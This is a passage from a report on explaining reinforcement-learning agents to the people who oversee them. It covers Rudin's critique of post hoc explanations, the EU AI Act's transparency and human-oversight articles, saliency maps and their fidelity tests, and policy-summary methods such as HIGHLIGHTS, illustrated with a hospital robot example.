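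Doctors can also notice trouble by watching the patient. If blood pressure falls after the policy lowers a dose, the doctor can intervene without knowing why the policy lowered it. This works if the harm shows early and is reversible. If the harm appears days later, or looks like the natural course of the disease, London's approach depends entirely on how well the trial covered similar patients.

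### Explanations that mislead

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin accepts that people need to understand high-stakes models, but argues for building interpretable models from the start instead of explaining black boxes afterward. She points out that a post hoc explanation can't match the original model completely, because an explanation that did would make the original unnecessary. If an explanation is right in 90% of cases, the reader can't tell which 10% it gets wrong.

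Rudin also disputes that this reduces accuracy, at least when the data's features already mean something to people. In her best-known example, a short list of rules based on age, sex and earlier offences did about as well as COMPAS, a commercial program whose workings are secret, at predicting whether a defendant would be arrested again.

The CoinRun example supports her argument. A readable version of the policy would have been roughly "go right, and jump over anything dangerous", and a reader would have noticed at once that the coin was missing from this rule. The post hoc display highlighted the coin, which encouraged the wrong conclusion that the policy depended on it.

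Her argument goes a little too far, because an explanation can be incomplete without being false. Hilton and colleagues' display missed some of the ways the network detected saws, but their edit confirmed that the pattern they had found steered the agent away from saws. They learned something true about the network because they tested the explanation by intervening, which most people who receive an explanation cannot do. The example of the defendants also involves a single prediction from a few meaningful facts, whereas a policy that acts on camera images has no such facts to start from. The section on policies written as trees, rules or programs covers the separate question of how often a readable policy can match a network in long tasks.

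For post hoc methods, the fourth premise therefore needs a condition, which is that someone has checked the explanations against the policy. Explanations checked this way can help people notice failures, but experiments with clinicians, drivers and teammates need to test whether they do so in practice.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union has put much of the argument into law. Articles 13 and 14 of its AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems and distinguish between providers, who develop or sell a system, and deployers, who use it.

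The European Commission's *Article 13*, in the version consolidated to 27 July 2026, requires a system to be transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The system's instructions must state how accurate it is, which foreseeable circumstances could reduce that accuracy, and which human oversight measures it needs. They must also describe the system's ability to explain its output, but only "where applicable".

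The European Commission's *Article 14* deals with the overseers. Providers have to deliver the system in such a way that these people can, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
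- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

This comes close to the second and third premises. Neither article, however, requires a reason for each action or specifies whether an explanation should be post hoc or intrinsic. A provider could plausibly argue that good test results, clear instructions and staff training are enough. Requiring overseers to be aware of automation bias is also much weaker than requiring them to resist it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) addresses the separate problem of how an authority would find out whether overseers have these abilities. A stop button may also not bring a system to a safe state, for example if a car halts in the fast lane or a pump abruptly stops delivering a drug.

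The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set out two ways a policy can count as high-risk. A system qualifies if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by a law listed in Annex I of the AI Act, and that product needs an assessment by an independent body. With some exceptions, it also qualifies if it has a use listed in Annex III, such as certain uses in employment.

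The duties were due to begin applying in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. It left the wording of Articles 13 and 14 alone but changed whom they reach. For the kinds of policy in this report, the position in December 2026 is roughly this:

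| Use | Route to high-risk status | Do Articles 13 and 14 apply? | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy in a medical device that needs independent assessment | Annex I, Section A | Directly | 2 August 2028 |
| Robot whose AI is a safety component, if the robot needs independent assessment | Annex I, Section B | Through new rules under the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |
| Automated driving function that is a safety component | Annex I, Section B | Through vehicle law | No fixed date |
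| Policy that assigns tasks to employees according to their behaviour | Annex III | Directly | 2 December 2027 |
| Learned teammate in a video game | None | No | Never |

The Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society's article *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* quotes a rule of thumb that medical devices using AI count as high-risk if they are roughly Class IIa or above on the EU's scale of device risk. Its examples include AI that regulates the dose in an infusion pump or controls a surgical robot. For vehicles, the law firm William Fry reports that the draft guidelines treat lane assistance as a safety component because its failure would endanger people, whatever its stated purpose.

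The amending regulation includes that idea in the definition of a safety component. A part that only improves convenience or efficiency doesn't count as one unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The hospital robot's collision avoidance would clearly count, but its route planner probably wouldn't if the worst result of a failure was a late arrival.

Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Commission may limit individual requirements, including those in Articles 13 and 14, where product law already gives equivalent protection.

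The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would change the place of medical devices in Annex I. The law firm Taylor Wessing, in *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (2026), expects the device rules to become the primary framework. Parliament's public health committee largely kept the proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported in late November that the full Parliament would vote in December. If the change becomes law, the duty to make a treatment policy's output interpretable may reach hospitals through medical device law, just as the duty for robots will come through machinery law.

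## Saliency maps: showing which inputs affected a decision

A saliency map marks the parts of an agent's input that most affected its output, usually as bright patches laid over the image. It is a local, post hoc explanation that most people can read at a glance. If the corridor robot slowed down and the brightest patch lay on the nurse rather than on the trolley behind her, the map would suggest that the nurse triggered the slowing. How well the map supports that conclusion depends on how it was computed.

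### Altering the input and rerunning the network

Many saliency maps for agents are made by perturbation, which means deliberately making small changes to the input. A program runs the network on the original input, then alters one region at a time and measures how much the output changes. The regions that change the output most get the brightest colour. This method needs only the network's inputs and outputs, so it works for any policy.

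Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blur a small patch around a point (i, j) and score that point by

$$S(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi(I) - \pi(I'_{i,j}) \rVert^2$$

Here, I is the current image, I′ is the same image with the blur applied, and π is the list of scores the network gives to the available actions. For actor-critic agents, a second map uses the critic's estimate of return in place of π.

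Suppose the corridor robot's network receives named sensor readings instead of camera images. A program replaces one reading at a time with a neutral value and notes the new Q-values (the numbers are invented):

| Reading replaced | Keep speed | Slow down | Detour | Fall in Q-value of slowing | Fall in advantage of slowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 | 7.2 | 7.0 | – | – |
| Person ahead | 8.0 | 7.6 | 7.1 | −0.4 | 0.43 |
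| Trolley behind her | 6.1 | 7.2 | 6.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Distance to the ward | 3.0 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 0 |

The advantage in the last column is the Q-value of slowing minus the average of all three Q-values. By that measure only the person matters, and without her the robot would keep its speed. By the raw Q-value, the distance to the ward matters most, even though it lowers all three values equally and so doesn't affect the choice. Greydanus and colleagues' formula adds up the changes for all actions, so it would score the ward distance at 13.5 and the person at 2.1.

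A method called SARFA avoids this. It converts the Q-values into shares that add up to one and measures the fall Δp in the chosen action's share. It then combines Δp with a second number K, which is 1 if the other actions keep their relative shares and shrinks as they change:

$$S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

The ward distance would score exactly 0 and the person about 0.25.

All of these numbers depend on the neutral value. Replacing "person at three metres" with zero would give the robot the same reading as someone touching it. Replacing it with the sensor's maximum range would indicate an empty corridor and produce a different map. Images have the same problem. Greydanus and colleagues point out that a grey square adds colour and edges, which might increase a classifier's confidence that the image shows an elephant. They chose blurring because it removes detail without adding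 much.

Perturbation is slow because the network has to run once for every alteration. Huber, Limmer and André (2022), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, timed several methods on images of 84 by 84 pixels. Covering one pixel at a time took about 11 seconds per map, and covering squares of two by two pixels took 2.8 seconds. Those times are fine for studying a recorded near miss, but too slow to help a nurse who is about to step in front of the robot.

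### Passing the output back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation leaves the input alone. It starts from one output, such as the 7.2 for slowing down, and divides that number among the neurons of the layer before, then among those of the layer before that, until it reaches the pixels. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) describes the constraint that the total stays the same from layer to layer. One common version, the z⁺ rule, divides a neuron's relevance in proportion to the positive contributions it received:

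$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{(a_j w_{jk})^+}{\sum_n (a_n w_{nk})^+}\,R_k$$

In this formula, a is a neuron's activity, w is the weight of a connection, and the plus sign means that negative contributions count as zero. If a neuron with relevance 6 receives contributions of 3, 2, 1 and −2, the four neurons that sent them get relevance values of 3, 2, 1 and 0.

Huber found such maps too crowded for people to follow in a video. His argmax rule gives everything to the largest contributor, so the four senders get 6, 0, 0 and 0. He applies it in the layers that process the image region by region and keeps the z⁺ rule elsewhere. In the game Space Invaders, the z⁺ map covered most of the aliens and all the obstacles, while the argmax map highlighted the outer aliens, which the agent could hit. The argmax map is easier to read, but it leaves out a sender that contributed 2.9 if another contributed 3.0. A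 small bright area therefore doesn't mean that the network used little information.

This method needs much less computation than perturbation, since it takes only one forward and one backward pass. But it requires access to the network's weights, and its scores don't predict what would happen if a pixel changed. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Production Scheduling via Explainable AI* (2024) notes that the modeller can decide what "relevance" means. The 7.2 still includes the value of delivering the medicines. For networks that estimate the value of the state and the advantage of each action separately, Huber traces each part on its own and colours them red and green.

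### Sharing the credit among inputs

Altering one input at a time fails when two inputs carry the same information. Suppose the robot detects the nurse with both a camera and a laser scanner, and either is enough to make it slow down. Hiding either reading alone doesn't change the robot's behavior, so a perturbation map would show both as unimportant.

Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, solve this by averaging over combinations. Saulières lists SHAP, a method based on them, among the classifier tools that researchers have reused for agents. If N is the set of all n inputs and v(S) is the output when only the inputs in S are present, input i receives

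$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The program adds the inputs one at a time in every possible order and averages the change that each input makes. Slowing beats keeping speed by 1.2 when one or both sensors work, but loses by 0.4 when neither does. Whichever sensor is added first therefore adds 1.6 and the other adds nothing, so each sensor's average is 0.8. These averages always add up to the difference between having all the inputs and having none.

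An exact SHAP calculation needs every subset of the inputs: 8 for three readings and more than a million for twenty. For images, programs have to group pixels and sample combinations. SHAP still needs a neutral value for each absent input, and it tests situations that may never occur, such as a camera detecting a person whom a working laser scanner misses. Huber and colleagues did not include SHAP in their benchmark, so the benchmark results below don't apply to it.

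### Why maps of policies are harder to read

When a classifier labels an X-ray as diseased, a radiologist can check whether the saliency map highlights the diseased tissue. An agent's action can't be checked this way, because the same map can fit several explanations. If the map highlights the nurse, the robot may be avoiding people, looking for someone to hand the medicines to, or using what it has learned about people gathering near the ward. The map shows which parts of the input the network used, but not what role they play in a plan.

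Greydanus and colleagues made saliency maps for an agent that played Pong, a simple tennis game. It won more than 95% of games, often with a shot its opponent couldn't return. While the agent prepared the shot, the map was bright around its own paddle and almost dark around the ball. They concluded that the agent had memorized a sequence of moves that worked against this one predictable opponent. They may well be right, but they blurred only the current frame, and this agent had a memory, so it could also have used earlier frames to predict where the ball was heading. The map fits both explanations, and which one is correct affects how the agent would play against a different opponent.

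The critic's estimate of the return causes further confusion. In the 2021 version of their paper, Huber and colleagues reported that every method except SARFA regularly highlighted the score display. The score indicates how well the game is going, so it affects the estimated return, but a player who saw it highlighted would probably assume the agent was using it to decide where to move.

### Checking maps against the network

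Huber and colleagues ran two kinds of fidelity test on five perturbation methods, using deep Q-networks for four Atari games and 1,000 states from each. The first was a sanity check that Julius Adebayo and colleagues devised for classifiers. It replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, one layer at a time from the output layer back, and makes a new map after each layer. If the map hardly changes, it can't be showing what the network learned.

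Most of the methods passed. The blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues did not fully pass. Its maps depended little on the weights of the output layer, which has the most direct effect on the action. Replacing the blur with black circles made little difference, but measuring only the chosen action, instead of all actions together, largely fixed the problem.

Huber had earlier run the same check on his argmax rule, and its maps also depended too little on the last layers, so they don't distinguish well between actions. A map meant to explain why the robot slowed down might look much like one for keeping its speed.

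Passing the check only rules out methods that don't work at all. The second test, the insertion metric, measures how good a map is. It starts from a completely obscured image and uncovers 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the image, beginning with those the map ranks highest. After each step it feeds the image to the agent. If the map picked the right pixels, the output rises early, and the area under the curve is large. Huber and colleagues measured both the Q-value and the advantage, and obscured the image either with black or with random noise. These are the average areas for Pac-Man:

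| Output measured, and how the test hides pixels | Black squares | Grey squares | SARFA, black circles | SARFA, blurred circles | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-value, black | 3.08 | 0.32 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| Advantage, black | 1.23 | −0.13 | 1.70 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Q-value, noise | 0.54 | 2.98 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Advantage, noise | −0.52 | 0.44 | −0.74 | 1.12 | −0.22 |

Only numbers in the same row are comparable. Plain squares did best at finding what affected the Q-value, and SARFA did best at finding what affected the choice of action. But both did well only when the test hid pixels in a way that suited them. Maps made with black shapes easily beat a random map when the test also covered pixels with black, but did worse than a random map when it used noise. Results also varied by game. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, versions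 of another method, LIME, did best on most measures.

These results probably overstate how well the methods work, because Huber and colleagues first tried 4,918 combinations of settings and chose ones that scored well on this same metric. They mention that researchers often adjust the settings by hand until the maps look reasonable, which favours maps that match what the researcher already believes. Black can also represent "nothing there" in most Atari games because the background is nearly black, but no colour would do so in a hospital corridor.

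### The case against reading maps as explanations

A saliency map can be faithful to the network and still lead people to a false conclusion. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents that rested on saliency maps. Forty proposed a reason for the agent's behaviour, but only three came with any further experiment.

They then tested three such claims by changing the game, for example by moving a wall or an enemy, instead of altering pixels. This ensured that the agent always received an image the game could produce.

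- **Tunnels in Breakout.** Agents often open a gap in the bricks and send the ball through it, and the gap is bright on the map. This suggests that the agent has learned to aim at gaps. When Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways or mirrored the scene, the brightness did not follow the gap as that account predicts.
- **The score in Amidar.** In this maze game the displayed score was often as bright as the player's own figure. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, counted it down, reset it or made it jump at random. The brightness hardly changed, but the agent earned less, and jumbled scores hurt it much more than frozen ones. The same map went with very different behaviour.
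- **Enemies in Amidar.** Nearby enemies looked brighter to the researchers. Measurements over 1,000 frames showed no substantial relationship between distance and brightness, and moving the enemies closer had almost no effect on it.

The last case is the most worrying for ordinary users, because even people who watched closely and knew the field saw a pattern that wasn't there. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but can't establish them. They recommend stating each hypothesis so that an experiment could refute it, by naming the highlighted object, what the agent has supposedly learned about it, and the behaviour that should follow.

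Huber and colleagues object that when such a hypothesis fails, nobody knows whether the map was wrong or the person misread it. A developer who wants to repair the method needs to know which, but the nurse ends up with a false belief about the robot either way.

Greydanus and colleagues had already provided some evidence in favour of maps. They trained agents on images with a few added pixels that revealed an expert's next move, and trained control agents on images where those pixels were random. The researchers couldn't tell the two apart from their play alone, but the maps showed the difference clearly. They also asked 31 students which of two Breakout agents had the more robust strategy. The share choosing the control agent rose from 35.5% after plain videos to 58.1% after videos with maps. All the students saw the plain videos first, so a second look may have helped a little. The added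 pixels were also unusually easy to spot, since they sat in their own corner of the screen, which an agent playing normally would not need to use.

Their most convincing example follows the procedure that Atrey and colleagues later recommended. In Ms. Pac-Man, the maps of several weak agents were dark around the ghosts, so the researchers inspected the rewards and found that the agent received no penalty for being caught by a ghost.

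### Maps combined with experiments

One response is to build the map into the agent. *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents* (Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues, 2019) added a module that weights parts of the image and displays the weights, and the agents played about as well as before. This removes the need for a separate explanation method, but people still have to interpret the map. Nine of the claims that Atrey and colleagues collected came from such built-in maps, and no one had tested any of them.

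Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, respond to Atrey and colleagues more directly. They add up the relevance assigned to each object, such as the ball, the paddle or the bricks, and average it over a fixed set of 50 inputs. They repeat this throughout training and compare agents under controlled conditions. They check the pattern with other saliency methods, then test it against behaviour.

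In Breakout, saliency maps ended up placing about 60% of relevance on the bricks for two types of agent based on Q-learning, and about 20% for two actor-critic types. If the maps were right, changing the bricks should hurt the Q-learning agents more. When Beylier and colleagues recoloured the bricks, the Q-learning agents lost nearly all their reward and the actor-critic agents lost almost none. Changing the score display or the upper wall, which had received little relevance, had no measurable effect on any of the agents.

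Another of their experiments is less conclusive. Simulated arms that learned to press coloured buttons relied mostly on the sense of their own joints and muscles. New agents, trained with buttons that moved, relied significantly more on the buttons. This suggests that the first group had memorized where the buttons were, but the experiment didn't test this directly by moving the buttons for those same agents. The approach also needs someone to label the objects in advance, and its averages describe an agent's general habits, so they can't explain why a robot braked at a particular moment.

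### What a nurse could infer from a bright patch

Suppose the robot slows down and a perturbation map is brightest on the nurse. She can infer that altering that part of the image as the program did would have changed the network's output at that moment. If the map measures the advantage, she can also infer that this part affected the choice of slowing down over the other actions. She can't infer that the robot recognizes people, because the bright patch may cover her shadow or white coat. She also can't infer that it will slow down for the next person.

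Dark areas of a saliency map are even less informative than bright ones, because the network may use information there that it also gets from elsewhere or remembers from a moment ago. A bright patch doesn't necessarily mean a strong effect, because programs usually rescale each map so that its brightest point stands out even when nothing in the image mattered much.

A saliency map is more useful when it highlights something unexpected. If the map is brightest on a wall clock, the robot may depend on something that should be irrelevant, which gives engineers a reason to investigate. A bright patch on the nurse only matches what everyone assumed, as the coloured coin did in CoinRun before the agent ran past it. In both cases, the next step is to change the corridor rather than the pixels. Engineers could cover the clock, or hang a white coat on a stand in the robot's path and see whether it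 slows down for that too.

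## Policy summaries: showing how the agent behaves in chosen situations

A policy summary is a small set of situations or clips that shows how an agent behaves. A nurse who wants to know how the corridor robot usually behaves could instead watch it for a whole shift, but it would spend most of that time in empty corridors. A policy summary is a global, post hoc explanation, but it gives no reasons for the agent's actions. Viewers have to infer the agent's habits and goals from what it did, so their conclusions depend heavily on which clips they see.

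### How HIGHLIGHTS selects clips

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, compare a summary to the videos that scouting agencies make of athletes, except that it should include failures too. Their algorithm, also called HIGHLIGHTS, looks for situations in which the choice of action matters. For a car, choosing between two streets that are equally fast would not count. Deciding whether to leave the motorway would, because missing the exit costs a lot of time. The program works as follows:

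1. Run the agent in a simulator. Amir and Amir ran 50 games of Pacman.
2. At every step, calculate the importance of the current state from the agent's Q-values.
3. Add the state to the summary if there is room. If the summary already has its five states, replace the least important one, provided the new state is more important.
4. Save the steps around it, so that viewers can see how the situation arose and how it ended. Each clip has 40 steps, ten of them after the important state.
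5. Wait 50 steps before adding another state, so that clips don't overlap.

This procedure can produce a summary of five nearly identical escapes from a ghost. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, therefore compares each new state with the most similar one in the summary and replaces that one if the new state is more important. A less important state can then stay in the summary unless a similar, more important one appears.

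Amir and Amir asked people which of several Pacman agents should play for them. People chose the better agent more often after watching HIGHLIGHTS clips than after watching random clips or the first clips of a game, and the variant of HIGHLIGHTS improved their choices further. But these agents calculated Q-values from seven hand-made features, so the experiment did not cover deep reinforcement learning.

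### Two ways to score importance

Amir and Amir subtract the lowest Q-value from the highest:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

When Huber adapted the algorithm to deep Q-networks, he subtracted the second-highest Q-value instead. For the corridor robot, the two scores come out like this:

| Situation | Keep speed | Slow down | Detour | Best minus worst | Best minus second-best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
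| Person ahead | 6.0 | 7.2 | 7.0 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Empty corridor | 8.0 | 7.9 | 7.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The encounter ranks first on both scores, but it scores four times as high as the empty corridor on best minus worst and only twice as high on best minus second-best. Best minus worst is high whenever some action would be bad, even one the robot would never take. If a second action is nearly as good as the best one, best minus second-best is low. The encounter therefore gets a low score on that measure because the detour is nearly as good as slowing down, even though keeping speed might hurt someone.

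Huber changed the score because his version of Pacman had nine actions, some of which overlapped, so that moving left and moving up-left often had the same effect. Two of his three agents also clearly avoided certain actions, so training had done little to correct the Q-values of those actions, and the lowest value could be almost arbitrary. But overlap is a problem for his score too. If left and up-left do the same thing and the network values both correctly, the gap between them is zero, even when every other direction leads into a ghost. Amir and Amir acknowledge that their own score is sensitive to the number of actions.

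Both scores also require a list of separate actions, which a robot that can steer at any angle doesn't have. *Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries* (2023) avoids this requirement by selecting clips according to how far two agents' behaviour diverges.

### Critical states

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) developed a similar idea at about the same time in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*. They call a state critical if a few actions in it are much better than the rest. Under one of their two definitions, a state is critical if its highest Q-value exceeds its average Q-value by more than a set threshold. The difference is 0.47 for the encounter and 0.13 for the empty corridor, so a threshold of 0.3 would make only the encounter critical.

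Their other definition suits policies that give a probability for each action. It uses entropy, a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread:

$$H = -\sum_a \pi(a|s)\,\ln \pi(a|s)$$

If the robot slows down with probability 0.9 and takes each of its two other actions with probability 0.05, the entropy is 0.39. If all three actions are equally likely, it is 1.10. Low entropy marks a critical state. This method works only if training encourages the agent to act randomly where the choice makes little difference, because otherwise the policy may have similar entropy in every state. Huang and colleagues trained their agents this way but still found the Q-values more reliable.

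They want people to compare the agent's critical states with their own. Suppose a car's critical states include pedestrians on a crossing but not pedestrians who cross elsewhere. A passenger who notices this can refuse the ride, or be ready to brake when someone steps into the road.

People may not notice such gaps. In an experiment with 72 participants, Huang and colleagues assembled sets of critical states for the game Pong, each with at most one error. Trust fell sharply when a set showed the agent making a wrong move. When a set left out an important situation, trust did not fall significantly, although participants tended to take control somewhat more often. Almost half of the people who saw a set with no errors wanted to take over in a situation much like one they had just watched the agent handle.

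A second experiment used two real driving policies, one trained for less than a third as long as the other. They crashed about equally often, once per 640 and once per 700 steps, but the less trained policy failed in some simple traffic situations. Sixty people saw either ten critical states from each policy, ten random states or a one-minute drive. Only those who saw critical states were significantly more inclined to take control from the less trained policy than from the other. They also trusted it less, but that difference was not significant.

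### Pacman summaries with and without saliency maps

In *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, first published in 2021, Huber, Weitz and colleagues tested whether people benefit from well-chosen clips, saliency maps, or both. They trained three deep Q-networks to play Pacman with different rewards. One earned the normal game score, one earned rewards only for eating power pills, which make the ghosts edible for a while, and one received an extra penalty when a ghost caught it.

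The 133 participants, recruited online, each saw one of four kinds of clips. The clips showed either moments selected by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV or random moments of play, with or without a green saliency map laid over them. Each summary showed five moments, with ten steps before and after each. The researchers blacked out the score so that participants couldn't use it to tell which agent was doing well.

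In the understanding task, participants described each agent's strategy and picked up to three objects that mattered most to it. The researchers had decided beforehand which answers were right. For the power-pill agent, for example, Pacman and power pills each earned a point, and any other object cost one. In the comparison task, participants saw the agents in pairs and chose which one should play on their behalf, with a small bonus for picking the one with the higher average score. Huber gives the detailed results:

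| Average result | Random clips | HIGHLIGHTS | Random clips with maps | HIGHLIGHTS with maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for picking objects | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.73 | 2.55 |
| Better agent chosen | 54% | 70% | 65% | 71% |
| Satisfaction in the understanding task (1–5) | 3.17 | 3.63 | 3.12 | 3.52 |

HIGHLIGHTS significantly improved object scores and satisfaction, both with and without maps. It also helped people choose the better agent, but this improvement was significant only without maps. People who saw plain random clips chose correctly 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

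The maps made no significant difference to any result. Two differences came closest to the usual threshold of p < 0.05. With random clips, 65% of choices were correct with maps and 54% without (p = 0.062). With HIGHLIGHTS clips, written descriptions scored 2.13 with maps and 1.50 without (p = 0.088). The descriptions suggest that HIGHLIGHTS clips helped people name what an agent was trying to get, such as power pills, while maps helped them notice that the agents mostly used information from the area around Pacman.

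### Why the maps added little

Most participants seem to have ignored the maps. Fewer than a third of their justifications in the understanding task mentioned the green highlighting, and even fewer did in the comparison task. Huber and colleagues suspect that participants found it hard to follow moving patches in a video while also following the game. Maps had helped people in earlier experiments that used still images.

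Those who did look at the maps could easily misread them. In pilot studies, some people thought an agent was good when its map highlighted many areas, because it seemed to be considering more information, but that agent had not yet learned which information mattered. The 17 people with training in AI who completed the comparison task did better with maps than without, but each group had only four or five of them, so the difference could easily be chance.

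The maps themselves may also have contributed to the poor result. The study used Huber's argmax method, whose maps differ little from one action to another. The agents also differed in their goals, which a map of where an agent "looks" may not reveal. The result is therefore evidence against playing this kind of map over a video for untrained viewers, but weaker evidence about its use by a specialist who studies a single frame. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), by some of the same researchers, instead paired the summaries with reward decomposition, which the next section explains.

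Researchers have since extended summaries to teams of agents, with modest results so far. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), 20 people rated a new kind of team summary as slightly more complete than a simpler one, but not significantly better in any other respect.

### Showing what an update changed

When developers update an agent, the people who already work with it need to know whether the new policy is better than the old one, and they tend to assume that it is. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) studied this in *Assessing Policy Updates* with 280 participants and an agent that collected coloured balls on a small board while avoiding lava. Participants knew how many points each ball was worth and how many the agent lost for lava and for each step.

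In each of five rounds, participants watched the agent and corrected its moves. The program then offered a new policy, chosen from a set of ready-made ones because it agreed best with the corrections. Three groups saw the old and new policies side by side and decided which to keep. They differed in the board on which they saw the two policies:

- **Same board:** the one on which they had just corrected the agent.
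- **Random board:** one drawn from a set of 18.
- **Most different board:** the one on which the two policies' scores were furthest apart.

A fourth group saw no clips. It only received a notice of the update, which the program adopted automatically.

In that fourth group, 65% of updates improved the agent's average score over the 18 boards. Someone who accepts every update will therefore be right most of the time, so the harmful updates are a better test of whether people can judge the agent. People who saw the most different board judged 72.7% of the harmful updates correctly, compared with 42.0% for people who saw the same board, who therefore accepted most of them.

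The same-board clips were better for judging whether the agent had improved on that particular board. When it had, 89.8% of the participants who saw these clips chose correctly, compared with 77.7% of those who saw the most different board. The same-board group also felt they could see more clearly how their corrections had changed the agent, and overall satisfaction was about equal in the two groups. A hospital that asked its staff which clips they found helpful would therefore have had no reason to drop the same-board clips, even though those clips led people to accept bad updates.

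At the end, participants could let the agent play a round for a bonus or play it themselves. Those who let the agent play had significantly better agents than those who played themselves, but only in the group that had seen the most different board. This suggests that people in that group relied on the agent appropriately and did not just trust it more.

The method needs a way to score both policies, and a program that can score them could simply report which one has the higher average. Clips are more useful when people care about something the score leaves out, but the board with the largest gap in score may not show that quality. That board can also mislead viewers. If a new policy scores 6 points higher on one board and 1 point lower on each of the other 17, its clip looks excellent even though its average has fallen. Solomon and colleagues acknowledge that their way of choosing boards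 may not work in other settings.

### Asking people to correct the robot

Watching clips is a passive way to learn. In mathematics classes, pupils who explain their reasoning or find the error in a wrong solution often remember the material better. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, tried both methods for teaching people the policies of two simulated robots, one that delivered a package like a taxi and one that could pick up a skateboard to save energy.

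The 39 participants watched demonstrations and then took short tests with feedback. One group predicted the robot's route on a new map. Another also explained its prediction in writing. The third saw a wrong route, explained what was wrong with it and corrected it. The wrong routes came from common mistakes in an earlier study. For example, many people had thought that driving through mud carried a smaller penalty than two extra steps, so they had sent the taxi through the mud when it should have gone around.

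The results supported none of Narayan's six hypotheses. The groups did not differ significantly in how well they predicted the robot, either immediately or about a day later, when 30 participants returned. The average number of correct routes rose between the two tests in the groups that explained or corrected, and fell in the group that only predicted. Narayan takes this as a sign of better retention. But the difference was far from significant (p = 0.59), and with eight to twelve people per group, a few individuals could have produced it. Narayan estimates that a proper test would need 20 to 40 people per group.

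The written explanations are more informative. Most people who gave them reasoned about what the robot would gain or lose, as in "not worth the detour", instead of copying what they had seen. These people generally predicted the robot better. Reasoning this way may help, or people who are good at the task may be more likely to do it.

### What dramatic clips leave out

A hospital manager who watches five HIGHLIGHTS clips of the corridor robot, each showing it brake just in time for somebody, might conclude that the robot is always close to hitting people. In the Pacman study, viewers saw five clips of 21 steps each from a recording of 10,000 steps. They saw only about 1% of what the agent had done, and the program had picked those clips for being unusual.

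The ordinary 99% of situations can matter more to the people who work around the robot. If it always drives close to the ward doors, nurses deal with that every day. But a summary that selects clips by differences in Q-values will leave this habit out as long as the values for the left and right sides of the corridor are nearly equal. Random clips would show the habit, but they miss rare dangers. If one situation in a hundred is hazardous, five random clips have only about a 5% chance of including one. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists other selection criteria, such as how often the agent meets a situation or how uncertain its choice of action is there. A sensible summary would probably mix common and important situations and state how often each one occurs.

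A worse problem arises when the agent is wrong about what matters. If the robot's sensors sit at chest height and miss a patient in a wheelchair, its Q-values would be 8.0, 7.9 and 7.7, the same as in an empty corridor, and the importance score would be 0.3. The summary would leave out this dangerous encounter, and the manager would see only five clips of the robot slowing down for people who are standing.

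The CoinRun agent had the same kind of blind spot, because its estimate of return barely depended on the coin. A summary based on that estimate would probably show jumps over lava and saws and leave out the moments when the agent ran past the coin. To detect the problem, viewers would have to notice that the coin was missing from the summary, and the Pong experiment suggests that most wouldn't.

The remedy is to choose at least some situations without using the agent's Q-values. Nurses could list the encounters that worry them, such as those with wheelchairs, and engineers could stage each one and film what the robot does. HIGHLIGHTS would still help find situations that nobody on the ward had thought of.

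Summarizing a treatment policy is harder because there is no video to show. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* describes summaries as unsuitable for tasks without visual input. That may be too strict, since a hospital could present five patients' charts with the doses the policy recommended. But a doctor would need much longer to read those charts than to watch five clips, and would have to know the right dose to spot a wrong one.

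## Explaining why the agent chose one action over another

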